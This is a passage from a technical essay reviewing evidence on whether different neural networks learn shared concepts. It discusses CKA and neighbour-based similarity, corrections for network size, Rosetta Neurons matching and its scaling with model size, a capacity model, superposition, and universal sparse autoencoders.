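u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

For any two images, write Δx for the difference in x, and so on. The squared distance between them in B is

Δu² + Δv² = (Δx + Δy)²/2 + (Δx − Δy)²/2 = Δx² + Δy²

which is the squared distance in A. All distances agree, so the nearest neighbours agree too, and both CKA and the neighbour score equal 1. Yet the correlation of x with u is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and no neuron in A correlates with any neuron in B more strongly than this. Network B simply has no neuron for dog faces. Its u rises for dog faces and also for lawns, while v rises for faces and falls for lawns.

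Mixing more neurons widens the gap. If each neuron in B is an equal mixture of 16 neurons from A, with suitable plus and minus signs, all distances still agree, but the best correlation drops to 1/√16, or 0.25. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues found best matches of about 0.3 for some neurons. Two networks could represent exactly the same things and still have matches that low.

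Neither convergence of similarity tables nor linear identifiability gives any reason to expect A's arrangement rather than B's, but the ReLU step might. It sets negative activations to zero one neuron at a time, so it would erase v whenever the lawn outweighs the face, and a network can't rotate its neurons before that step without changing what it computes. This fits the finding by Bau and colleagues that random rotation destroys most of the concept detectors in a trained layer. But the ReLU step explains only why some axes are special. Explaining why different networks would learn the same ones requires a further account, such as a model of how networks divide limited capacity among concepts.

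Sparsity offers a way to recover the concepts. If dog faces and lawns are both rare, a typical picture of a dog's face activates one neuron in A but two in B. An analyst who looks for the directions that describe each image with the fewest active entries would find x and y in either network. If x and y were independent and followed bell curves instead, u and v would too, and no statistic could show which pair was the original. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that align whole representations, which typically allow rotations, and dictionary methods, which assume that the underlying representation is sparse. Inferring that networks share concepts because their representations are similar requires this extra assumption, or another that singles out the same directions.

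### How much of the similarity comes from size

A more basic problem is that whole-representation scores can be high for networks with nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trace this to two effects of network size.

Width, the number of neurons in a layer, inflates CKA. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points are almost all at right angles to one another. Each image then resembles only itself, so every network's similarity table has large values only along the diagonal. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of images, the score approaches 1 as the layers widen, even if the networks share only part of their signal. In their model, two networks that share half of their variance have a true CKA of 0.25, but the measured value would be nearly 1 if the layers were wide enough. The neighbour score avoids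 this problem because chance agreement for k neighbours and n images is k ÷ (n − 1) at any width.

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of a vision network with every layer of a language network and reported the score of the best pair. This method inflates any similarity score more for deeper networks, because it picks the best from more pairs. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs and two of 40 layers have 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of 144.

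Their correction is a null baseline. They shuffle the images in one network so that its bulldog lines up with the other's lorry, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ), or zero if this is negative

A raw score of 0.60 with τ at 0.50 would become 0.20. For searches over layers, they repeat the whole search on each shuffle, so the baseline includes the advantage of picking the best pair.

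Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision networks with language models, using 204 pairs and 1,024 images with captions. They asked how strongly each score rises with the capability of the language model, measured as a correlation:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
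| Distance remaining after the best rotation (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, but the evidence that better models agree more about overall geometry mostly disappeared. Agreement about neighbours barely changed, though it rose with capability most clearly for the ten nearest and levelled off for the nearest hundred. Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models agree on the exact distances to close neighbours, and most pairs did no better than chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a similar drop, with only about 5% of the alignment remaining when two models had to assign nearly equal similarities to the neighbours they shared.

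Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since matching the whole geometry would imply matching neighbours but not the other way round. Huh and colleagues can fairly claim that their main result still holds, because they had already rejected CKA in favour of comparing neighbours. The stronger idea of a single shared geometry is less well supported.

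The tests of convergence compared images with text or video with text, so they are only indirect evidence about pairs of vision networks. Two vision networks given the same photographs may well agree more than those pairs did. The inflation does affect vision networks, however. Among pairs from two families of vision transformers, the baseline that Gröger and colleagues had to subtract rose with the pair's combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. Comparisons of large vision networks with small ones therefore need the correction.

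The loss of global agreement is also weak evidence against shared concepts. Stretching one axis changes the distances but keeps the directions, so CKA could fall sharply even if every concept in A still had its counterpart in B. But agreement about neighbours doesn't establish shared concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical measures like these can't resolve the kind of ambiguity Räz illustrated with the shiny tube, and suggests analysing what representations do in a task instead.

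### One skull and two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the argument that training finds simple, shared solutions. It compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image. Each hidden neuron's activations across all positions also form an image, which shows everything the neuron does.

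Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from small random variations. One of the networks produced this way draws a skull, though nobody had set that as a goal. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture from random weights, using standard gradient descent, until its skull looked identical.

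The two networks have little in common internally. The bred network represents the left-right symmetry of the skull early and keeps it through the layers, with separate neurons for the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It builds the picture from only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close one eye, while every single-weight change in the trained network distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because one idea is split into several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect each other. They found the same contrast for two other pictures, and the trained networks remained fractured when built with ReLU.

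Unlike in the rotation example, the trained network probably doesn't simply have the same concepts in rotated form. Kumar and colleagues point out that its neurons contain fine, high-frequency patterns that look nothing like parts of a skull. They still found disorder when they looked at the network's main directions of variation instead of its neurons, and when they changed weights along random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. A more complicated relation between the networks is harder to exclude.

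The experiment shows that networks can behave identically without sharing the same concepts. It also counts against the argument from simplicity, because gradient descent didn't find a tidy solution that existed within the same architecture. But Huh and colleagues claim convergence for large networks that perform many tasks, and drawing one skull is a very narrow task. The identifiability theorem doesn't apply either, because these networks predict three colour values rather than choosing among many labels.

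The skull comparison is also limited as evidence about universality because it pairs one bred network with one trained network, whereas nearly all the vision networks that researchers compare are trained by some form of gradient descent. It can't show whether two networks trained that way would share the same fractured concepts or each fracture the skull differently. If they did share them, the universal concepts would be a product of the training method as much as of the world.

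The skulls do show that differences between concepts would become visible when a network's weights are changed. The finished skulls look the same, but changing a weight might open the mouth in one network's image and make the face fall apart in the other's. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as cases where two networks are equivalent under observation but disagree under intervention.

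## Matching individual neurons across networks

None of these theories implies that two networks will have matching neurons, so researchers have had to compare the neurons directly. Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this in 2015 for four networks of the same design. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues compared networks that differ in design, task and kind of supervision. The name comes from the Rosetta Stone, whose three versions of one text let scholars decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs.

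### How the matching works

Neurons that respond to dog faces may be in different layers in two networks, and an activation of 2 may be strong in one network and weak in the other. The method therefore compares every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, using a measure that ignores the scale of their activations.

Both networks first process the same images. For each image, a neuron produces a map of activations, one for each position. The researchers use the values after the ReLU step (or after GeLU, a smoother version of it), because they found that the maps are more distinct there. Maps from different layers have different sizes, so the method enlarges the smaller map by interpolation until the two line up. It then computes the Pearson correlation over all images i and positions p:

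corr(u, v) = Σ (u(i,p) − ū)(v(i,p) − v̄) ÷ √(Σ (u(i,p) − ū)² × Σ (v(i,p) − v̄)²)

where ū and v̄ are the two neurons' mean activations. The result is 1 if the neurons rise and fall together exactly, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Because the sums run over positions as well as images, the neurons also have to respond in the same places. A dog-face neuron and a lawn neuron would not correlate strongly even if every dog in the images stood on a lawn.

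*Rosetta Neurons* calls this correlation a "distance" and defines a neuron's nearest neighbours as those that minimise it. Taken literally, this would match each neuron with the ones whose activations have the lowest correlation with its own. The researchers clearly mean the highest correlation, since they define Rosetta Neurons as neurons with positively correlated activations.

The next step keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. Suppose networks A and B have three neurons each, with these correlations:

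| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (dog face) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 (fur) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 (lawn) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A2's best match is B1, at 0.5, but B1 correlates more strongly with A1, at 0.9, so the rule keeps A1–B1 and drops A2–B1. It also keeps A3–B3, although those two correlate at only 0.4. The rule depends on how a pair ranks among the alternatives, not on how strong the correlation is, so A2 has no partner even though its best correlation is higher than A3's.

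The 2023 search used a looser version with K = 5, which keeps a pair if each neuron is among the other's five best matches. This would keep every pair in a three-neuron example, but it is still strict in networks with thousands of neurons.

### Joining several networks through a generator

The images in the 2023 search came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and it trains against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. The method can correlate the activations of a generator's neurons as it produces a picture with those of a recognition network's neurons as it processes the same picture.

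To extend the comparison to several recognition networks, the researchers matched each one with the same generator. If a generator neuron has a match in every recognition network, it and its matches form one Rosetta Neuron. The researchers did not compare the recognition networks directly with one another, which weakens the result somewhat. Two neurons that each correlate at 0.7 with the same generator neuron may not correlate with each other at all. If both correlations were 0.9, the two neurons would have to correlate with each other at 0.62 or higher.

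A generator can also have several neurons for one concept, such as a face or an edge. To merge these duplicates, the researchers used the same rule to match the generator's neurons with each other, then grouped Rosetta Neurons whose generator neurons matched. Each group counts as one concept in the final dictionary, which here means a list of matched neurons rather than the set of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns.

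### Results from 2023

The search covered eight networks. Three were GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL). The other five were a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained without labels (DINO), a transformer trained to fill in hidden patches (MAE), and a ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions (CLIP). The researchers couldn't match GANs with each other because it is hard to make two GANs produce the same picture, so a single concept could span at most six networks.

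With 1,600 generated images, the search typically found about 50 concepts for a dataset. Those for the ImageNet category "tench", a freshwater fish, included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because photographs of tench often show an angler holding one. Other concepts, such as contour, shading and skin tone, were not objects.

The networks varied less in training data than in design. All the recognition networks except CLIP, and two of the three generators, were trained on ImageNet. A concept such as an angler's hand could recur across most of them because they were trained on the same photographs. The 2023 work also had no null baseline from untrained networks or shuffled images, so it doesn't establish how many of the 50 concepts would have appeared under those conditions too.

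The researchers used the matched neurons for inversion, the task of finding the random numbers that make a generator reproduce a given photograph. As a baseline, they searched for a picture that another network would represent similarly to the photograph. They then added a term that rewards a picture if the generator's matched neurons have the same activation maps as their partners in the recognition networks. On 5,000 photographs, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels (dB), which means squared error fell by about 28%. Using matches with a single DINO network gave 15.06 dB, so the other networks added little.

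This shows that the matches carry useful information about what is where in a picture. It is weaker evidence that matched neurons are special, because they were not compared with the same number of unmatched ones. A term that rewarded the right layout in some other way might have helped as much.

Editing gives more direct evidence about individual concepts. The researchers picked one or two matched neurons that seemed to correspond to an object, set their maps to the lowest value, and searched for new random numbers that would produce those maps. They changed the random numbers because overwriting the activations directly left visible flaws in the pictures large GANs produced. Lowering the maps emptied a glass of beer, reduced the stream of water in a fountain and removed the food from a plate. Raising them could add a tongue to a dog. The edits support the claim that these neurons track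 beer or food in the generator, but they don't test whether the recognition networks use their matching neurons.

The matched neurons can also help identify a concept. One of them responded to red hats in photographs, but images optimised to activate it showed other red objects, so the concept was probably the colour red.

*Rosetta Neurons* also reports a matched pair of neurons, one in StyleGAN-XL and one in a DINO network, that responded to dogs' tongues. In one picture the tongue wasn't visible, yet both neurons responded where it would normally be, so "tongue" is not an accurate label for them. They may have been detecting the lower part of the muzzle. The researchers treat this as a risk of any method based on correlation, since a tongue nearly always appears in the same surroundings. Comparing the two networks could not reveal the apparent mistake, because both responded the same way.

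The method also failed on diffusion models, which were replacing GANs as image generators at the time. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps, each of which takes the partly cleaned image from the previous step as input. The researchers speculated that this image determines the outcome of each step more than any neuron does, so the neurons adjust an existing image instead of generating one.

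### Larger networks have more shared neurons but a smaller share of them

In their 2026 paper on neuron populations, Dravid and colleagues returned to diffusion models, using newer ones that turn noise into a finished picture in a single step. Matching worked, which fits the earlier speculation about partly cleaned pictures but doesn't prove it. They then asked how the number of Rosetta Neurons changes as networks grow.

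They matched the diffusion models with three families of vision transformers: OpenCLIP, trained with captions; DINOv2, trained without labels; and Pixio, trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The models had from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. They counted only neurons in the MLP layers, which process each patch separately and alternate with layers that pass information between patches. This gave 40,000 to 600,000 neurons per model. They used 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and tightened the matching rule to K = 1, as in the three-neuron table.

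For each pair of families they matched models of similar size, counted the Rosetta Neurons, and fitted the curve

R = c × N^α

where R is the number of shared neurons, N is the average number of neurons in the two models, and c and α are constants. The exponent α came out between about 0.5 and 0.7. A similar pattern held when they counted only neurons shared by three models.

An exponent below 1 means that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the network. At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6, or about four times, as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls to about 40% of its original value. At the ends of the fitted range, it would fall to 32% or 50% of that value. From 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, an exponent of 0.6 would give about five times as many shared neurons, at about a third of the original fraction.

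The direction of this trend is better supported than the exact law. The curves fit almost perfectly, but each has only three to five points, and a two-parameter curve can fit so few points well without being the true relation. The generators also differ in more than size, since the three smallest come from one family and the two largest come from two other families with different training.

The 2026 work added the null baselines that the earlier search lacked. Untrained networks gave few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with network size. In a second test, Dravid and colleagues shuffled the image positions in one of two trained networks. This left every neuron's range of activations unchanged but destroyed the correspondence between the networks. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no trend by network size.

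These baselines matter because it is hard to predict how many matches chance would produce. If the N² correlations in the table were independent random numbers, each would have about a 1 in 2N chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, so about half of the N neurons would have a mutual best match. The shuffled networks gave far fewer, probably because a few neurons were the best match for many others. So the counts in trained networks depend on shared responses to the images. But the rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts may include weakly correlated pairs.

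Allowing more than one nearest neighbour raised the number of matches but left the exponents in a similar range. The list of matches became stable only as the number of images approached 50,000, so the details of dictionaries made from 1,600 images are somewhat doubtful. Generated images were a reasonable substitute for real ones. For one OpenCLIP and one DINOv2 model, they gave about 93% as many matches as photographs did, and about 86 of every 100 matches found with photographs also appeared with generated images (an overlap of roughly 0.8, measured as the matches common to both lists divided by all the matches on either).

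In Li and colleagues' experiment, the one-to-one matches were mostly near the input. In OpenCLIP, the shared neurons were at many depths, though the 300-million-parameter model had more of them in its early layers.

Unlike in the other model families, the number of shared neurons in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, didn't rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps intermediate representations close to statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons organise concepts. If so, the growth in shared neurons depends on the training method as well as on size and data, and the next family of models may not show steady growth either.

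Exponents for language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters were in the same range. Shared neurons were also more selective in larger language models, and in two model families their strongest activations shifted towards code and mathematics as model size increased.

### Whether the shared neurons are easier to interpret

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether shared neurons are more likely than other neurons to respond to one coherent concept. For each neuron, they collected the 20 images that activated it most and marked where it responded. They gave the marked images to GPT-5.4, a language model that can also process images, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all the responses. They did this at each model size for five separate sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 others.

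In OpenCLIP, the proportion of neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the others. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern, which Dravid and colleagues call the Neuron Polarization Effect. Together with the counts, this means that a larger network has more monosemantic shared neurons, but an even larger number of neurons that are harder to interpret.

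The reliability of this result depends on how accurate the judge is. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 was given a neuron's top 20 images and had to pick which five of ten new images would also excite the neuron. It was right for 79% of the images, against 50% for guessing. But the five wrong answers came from the half of the images that excited the neuron least, so they were fairly easy to reject. The test also used random neurons from the smallest OpenCLIP model, so it gives little evidence of how well the judge handles a more obscure neuron in a model fifty times the size.

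The top 20 images can also make a neuron seem more selective than it is. A neuron that responds strongly to dog faces and weakly to teapots might have only dogs among its top 20. Dravid and colleagues found that fewer neurons were judged monosemantic when the judge saw more images, though the gap between shared and other neurons stayed about the same. The judgment also depends on how broad a concept can be. A neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one concept if "mammal" counts as a concept, but two if only species do.

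These problems affect the absolute percentages more than the comparison, since both groups went through the same procedure. The difference between the groups is still decent evidence that shared neurons are easier to describe. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people find shared neurons easier to understand.

### A model of limited capacity

To explain both trends, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which concepts compete for clean neurons. They assume that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They rank the concepts by importance, so that r = 1 is the most useful for reducing the network's error, and assume that importance falls as a power of rank:

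w_r = r^(−β), with β > 1

In the model, each concept has an isolation score s_r, defined for the neuron that isolates it best. The score is the variance that the concept contributes to this neuron, divided by the rest of the neuron's variance, which includes some fixed noise. A score of 9 means that the concept accounts for nine tenths of the neuron's variance.

The score determines how well the neuron matches its counterpart in another network. Suppose both networks have a neuron with score s for the same concept, and that they mix in other concepts independently. The two neurons then correlate at

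s ÷ (1 + s)

which is 0.9 for a score of 9 and 0.5 for a score of 1. A concept becomes a Rosetta Neuron if its score reaches some threshold τ. The model takes τ to be greater than 1 because one neuron can't then pass the threshold for two concepts, since neither could supply more than half of the variance if the other did.

Isolating a concept in a neuron makes that neuron more informative about the concept. If the concept's activation and the interference are both normally distributed, reading a neuron with score s reduces uncertainty about the concept by ½ log(1 + s). The same increase in s therefore helps more when the neuron is very mixed than when it is nearly pure. Dravid and colleagues assume that the total variance of N neurons' activations is at most a constant times N. If the noise in each neuron is fixed, the scores can then add up to at most κN, for some constant κ.

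The network's problem is therefore to

maximise Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

At the optimum, a small amount of extra isolation must be worth the same for every concept that has any. Otherwise, moving some of it from one concept to another would help. The value of a little more isolation is r^(−β) ÷ (1 + s_r), so this quantity is equal for all of these concepts. If r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out, then s is 0 there and the common value is r₀^(−β). Solving for s_r gives

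s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r up to r₀, and zero beyond

To find r₀, one adds up these scores and sets the total equal to the budget. Replacing the sum by an integral from 1 to r₀ gives

κN = (r₀^β − βr₀)/(β − 1) + 1

For large r₀, the first term dominates because β is greater than 1, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Concepts pass the threshold τ if their rank is at most r₀ × (1 + τ)^(−1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of Rosetta Neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β).

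When β = 2, the budget equation simplifies to κN = (r₀ − 1)². With κ = 1 and 10,000 neurons, r₀ is 101. If τ is 3, concepts ranked up to half of r₀ pass, which gives about 50 shared neurons. With a million neurons, r₀ is 1,001 and about 500 concepts pass, so a hundred times as many neurons gives ten times as many shared ones. With that increase, the isolation score of the tenth concept rises from about 100 to about 10,000.

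The model also explains the polarisation. As the network grows, the important concepts get cleaner neurons, and their average score grows as N^((β−1)/β). The number of other concepts grows at least in proportion to N, but the total isolation available to them grows only as N^(1/β), so their average score falls towards zero.

### Which assumptions do the work

The exponent follows from the assumption about importance. The measured range of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β between 2 and about 1.4, but Dravid and colleagues don't measure β independently. The model can fit any exponent between 0 and 1, so its agreement with the counts is not a strong test. If importance instead fell exponentially with rank, the same derivation would give a count that grows only with the logarithm of N. If β were below 1, the count would grow in proportion to N and the shared fraction would not shrink.

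The logarithmic form of the benefit matters just as much. If the network gained from a smaller squared error in reading each concept instead of from lower uncertainty, the benefit would be s ÷ (1 + s). Repeating the derivation then gives a count that grows as N^(2/β) if β is above 2, and in proportion to N if it is below. A β of 1.67 produces the observed exponent of 0.6 under the logarithmic benefit, but no shrinkage under squared error. The power law in the data therefore can't confirm the form of the benefit and the value of β separately.

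The model's least natural assumption is that a network benefits from having a concept in a single neuron. The next layer computes weighted sums of many neurons, so, as in the rotation example, it could use a dog-face direction spread over 50 of them. Training may favour single neurons for good reasons, such as the ReLU step, but the model assumes this preference rather than explaining it. Dravid and colleagues say that the effect still needs to be derived from training itself.

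They also assume that networks trained on comparable data have approximately the same concepts, ranked in the same order, which is close to the universality hypothesis itself. So the model explains which shared concepts appear as matching neurons, but it can't be used as evidence that networks share concepts.

Dravid and colleagues ran a simulation to check the link between the theory and the matching procedure. They built artificial activations with the predicted isolation scores for pairs of networks with up to 131,072 neurons, then applied the usual matching rule. The match counts grew with network size, with exponents within about 0.05 of 1/β. This supports the claim that mutual matching can pick out well-isolated concepts, but it doesn't show that trained networks allocate capacity this way, because the researchers built the predicted scores into the simulation.

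The best support for the model is that it uses one mechanism to explain both why the fraction of shared neurons shrinks as networks grow and why those neurons become cleaner. A theory that explained only the shrinking fraction would give us no particular reason to expect cleaner neurons.

### What one-to-one matching misses

One-to-one matching can miss a shared concept in several ways, so the shrinking fraction doesn't show that large networks have less in common.

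Duplicate neurons are the simplest case. Li and colleagues suggested that one network may use more neurons than another for the same concept, and the strict rule would then leave the extra ones unmatched. Larger networks may have more duplicates, which would reduce the matched fraction even if every neuron were clean. Dravid and colleagues' test with more neighbours would let some duplicates match, but the exponent hardly changed, which is evidence against duplicates being the full explanation.

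Mixing is probably the larger problem. The rotation example compared clean neurons with mixed ones, but two mixed neurons can match even less well. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* describes a case where neurons in network A combine concept 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while neurons in network B combine 2 with 3 and 4 with 5. The best match between any two neurons is 0.5, although both networks represent the same concepts.

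The same work tested whether training produces such differences. The researchers trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial concepts into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the random starting weights. When the comparison was limited to concepts that both networks in a pair represented, almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5, because the two networks had grouped the concepts differently. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the dictionary entries instead of the neurons. The matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for those with 8, and the researchers suspect this is because the two networks had few concepts in common. Low neuron scores alone would not have distinguished networks that group shared concepts differently from networks that share few concepts.

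They found a similar improvement in the deep layers of identical networks trained on ImageNet from different random starts. Li and colleagues had found a high proportion of unmatched neurons in the deeper layers of their networks, and this result suggests that some of those neurons may have carried the same concepts in different mixtures.

Comparing whole layers instead of single neurons has the same problem. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derive that if two networks compress the same n concepts into m neurons by independent random mixtures, CKA and related measures give a similarity score of about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks that each store the same 1,000 concepts in 100 neurons would therefore score only about 0.1, and two less compressed networks that share only some concepts can score higher. Predicting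 one network's neurons from weighted sums of the other's also fails, because weighted sums of 100 neurons can't separate 1,000 concepts.

Random mixtures are close to the worst case, and networks trained similarly may mix concepts in more similar ways. But when Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the pretrained vision networks DINO and CLIP, the dictionary entries aligned better than the raw activations did. This would be expected if the networks stored some of the same concepts in different mixtures.

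## Training one concept dictionary for several networks

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several networks at once, as Thasarathan and colleagues do with their universal sparse autoencoder, rather than match separate dictionaries. The networks then share the same numbered entries. If the training works, each entry stands for the same concept in every network, but most of the difficulty is in checking whether it does.

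### One code, several decoders

Each network i has its own encoder and its own decoder, but all the networks use the same numbered list of entries. As in an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the encoder turns the network's activations A_i into a sparse code Z with at most K active entries:

Z = TopK(W_i(A_i − b_i))

where training sets W_i and b_i. Any network's decoder can use this code, and ZD_j is an attempt to rebuild the activations of network j. If entry 12 stands for dog faces, D_j contains a dog-face vector for network j, and the code gives the amount of it to add at each patch.

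Each training step picks one network at random, encodes a batch of its activations, and rebuilds the activations of all M networks from that one code. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σ ‖A_j − TopK(W_i(A_i − b_i)) D_j‖, summed over j = 1 to M

Each training step uses one randomly chosen network's encoder, because encoding every network would take too much memory and computation, and training on random pairs converged slowly. If the step picks network A, a code that only A's decoder could use would reconstruct A's activations well but leave large errors for B and C.

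Each step updates only the chosen network's encoder and decoder. B's decoder therefore learns only from B's codes, while the encoders are trained to produce codes that agree across networks. When A is chosen, its encoder learns to produce codes that B's current decoder can turn into B's activations.

Crosscoders are a related design from around the same time. Thasarathan and colleagues mention that Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained them to compare a single model before and after fine-tuning. That should be an easier case, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and many directions probably line up already.

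Thasarathan and colleagues trained their dictionary on the last-layer activations of three networks, using images from ImageNet. DINOv2 learned without labels, SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and the third network, a vision transformer (ViT), was trained on the ImageNet labels. The dictionary has 6,144 entries, eight times the 768 dimensions of the widest of the three layers. Because the three codes have to refer to the same patches, they resized DINOv2's grid of patches to match the other two. They also standardised each network's activations to remove differences in scale.

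### Firing entropy and co-firing

An entry "fires" on a patch if its activation exceeds a small threshold. Let p_i be network i's share of all the times that an entry fires. Then

firing entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i ÷ log M

If an entry fires on 300 patches in each of three networks, every p_i is 1/3 and the entropy is 1. If it fires on 300 patches in two networks and never in the third, the entropy is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. An entry that fires in only one network has an entropy of 0.

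Thasarathan and colleagues found two peaks in the distribution, at 1 and at about 0.6. The upper peak contains more than 1,000 entries, roughly a sixth of the dictionary. They interpret the lower peak as concepts that favour two networks, which fits the score of 0.63 for an entry that fires equally in two networks and never in the third. But an entry that fires 800 times in one network and 100 times in each of the others scores 0.58, so some of the entries near that peak may fire mostly in one network.

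Entropy also says nothing about where an entry fires. An entry could fire on 300 dog faces in one network, 300 lorries in another and 300 lawns in the third, and still score 1. The second measure deals with this:

co-fire proportion in network i = patches where the entry fires in all M networks ÷ patches where it fires in network i

Suppose the entry fires on 300 patches in each network, and 150 of these are the same in all three. The proportion is then 0.5 for each network. If DINOv2's encoder fired on 600 patches instead, with the same 150 shared, its proportion would drop to 0.25 while the other two stayed at 0.5.

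The average co-fire proportion was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. So when an entry fires in one network, it usually does not fire in at least one of the others. This is still far more agreement than independent firing would give. An entry that fired independently on 1% of patches in each network would have a co-fire proportion of 0.01², or 0.0001.

The entries that contribute most to reconstruction co-fire more often. According to the paper's text, roughly the first 100 co-fire 50–80% of the time, while a figure caption gives 60–80% for the first 200. Thasarathan and colleagues also suggest that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2. The averages are weak evidence for this because a co-fire requires all three networks to fire, so DINOv2's lower figure could just mean that its encoder fires more often when the others don't.

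### What the shared dictionary rebuilds

R² is the share of the variance in a network's activations that a reconstruction captures. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The shared dictionary was somewhat less accurate than dictionaries trained on each network alone. It reached 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for the separate dictionaries.

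Rebuilding a network from another network's code is much harder than rebuilding it from its own. Thasarathan and colleagues report a positive R² for every cross-network pairing. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained the method on the same three networks and got an average R² of 0.61 within networks but only 0.20 across them. One network's code therefore contains some information about another, but misses most of what the other network represents.

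The entries generalized fairly well to images unlike those used in training. On image sets of textures and celebrity faces, R² ranged from 0.45 to 0.75. One entry that responded to animals' lower jaws in ImageNet also responded to human jaws, and a checkerboard entry responded to both tiles and crossword puzzles. Thasarathan and colleagues also found entries for thin, wiry objects, bolts in metal or rubber, auditoriums, and places where an object touches the ground. They could not interpret a small percentage of the entries.

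### Optimising an image for each network

Thasarathan and colleagues use the name coordinated activation maximisation for their method of optimising a separate image for each network. For an entry k and a network i, they search for the image x that maximises

Z_k(x) in network i − λR(x)

where R penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search changes only the phase of the image's spatial frequencies and leaves their magnitudes alone, which helps to keep the result looking natural.

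Several sets of images agreed well, including those for curves, crosses and keypads. But DINOv2's images showed simple patterns at a much larger scale than the other networks' images did, and its curve entry responded more strongly to larger curves. The label "curves" is accurate for all three networks, but it omits this difference, which might matter for predicting how a network would respond to a small curve.

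The method is better at revealing differences between networks than at ruling them out. Each image comes from a single search, so two networks could produce similar images for an entry and still respond differently to many photographs.

### Concepts found in one network

Entries with low firing entropy fire almost entirely in one network. Those specific to DINOv2 included the vanishing points and tilted scenes already described, as well as uphill surfaces in the background, groups of objects at different depths, the top faces of boxes and the brims of domes. Most of these concern a scene's three-dimensional shape.

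The entries specific to SigLIP linked pictures with related writing. One responded to star shapes and to the word "star", or even some of its letters, on a bottle cap or a sign. Another responded to musical instruments and printed notes. The dictionary was not trained on activations from SigLIP's text encoder, so these associations must have been in its image encoder.

Thasarathan and colleagues explain both groups by how the models were trained. DINOv2 learns to give consistent outputs for different crops of an image and to fill in hidden patches, which could encourage it to represent geometry. SigLIP learns from captions, and a caption for a photograph of a star-shaped sign may well contain the word "star". These explanations are sensible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the entries. A direct test would be to change one part of DINOv2's training and check whether the entries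 for depth disappear.

### Whether the training creates the agreement

Training favors codes that can reconstruct the activations of all three networks, so the method itself may produce some of the agreement between them. How serious this is depends on what the networks are claimed to share.

A positive R² on images outside the training set means that the networks share some information. If two networks responded to images in unrelated ways, a code from one wouldn't help predict the other's responses to new images, and the best decoder would have an R² of about 0. The shared information may be fairly basic, though, since even untrained networks respond to brightness and colour. Thasarathan and colleagues don't report what their method finds in untrained networks.

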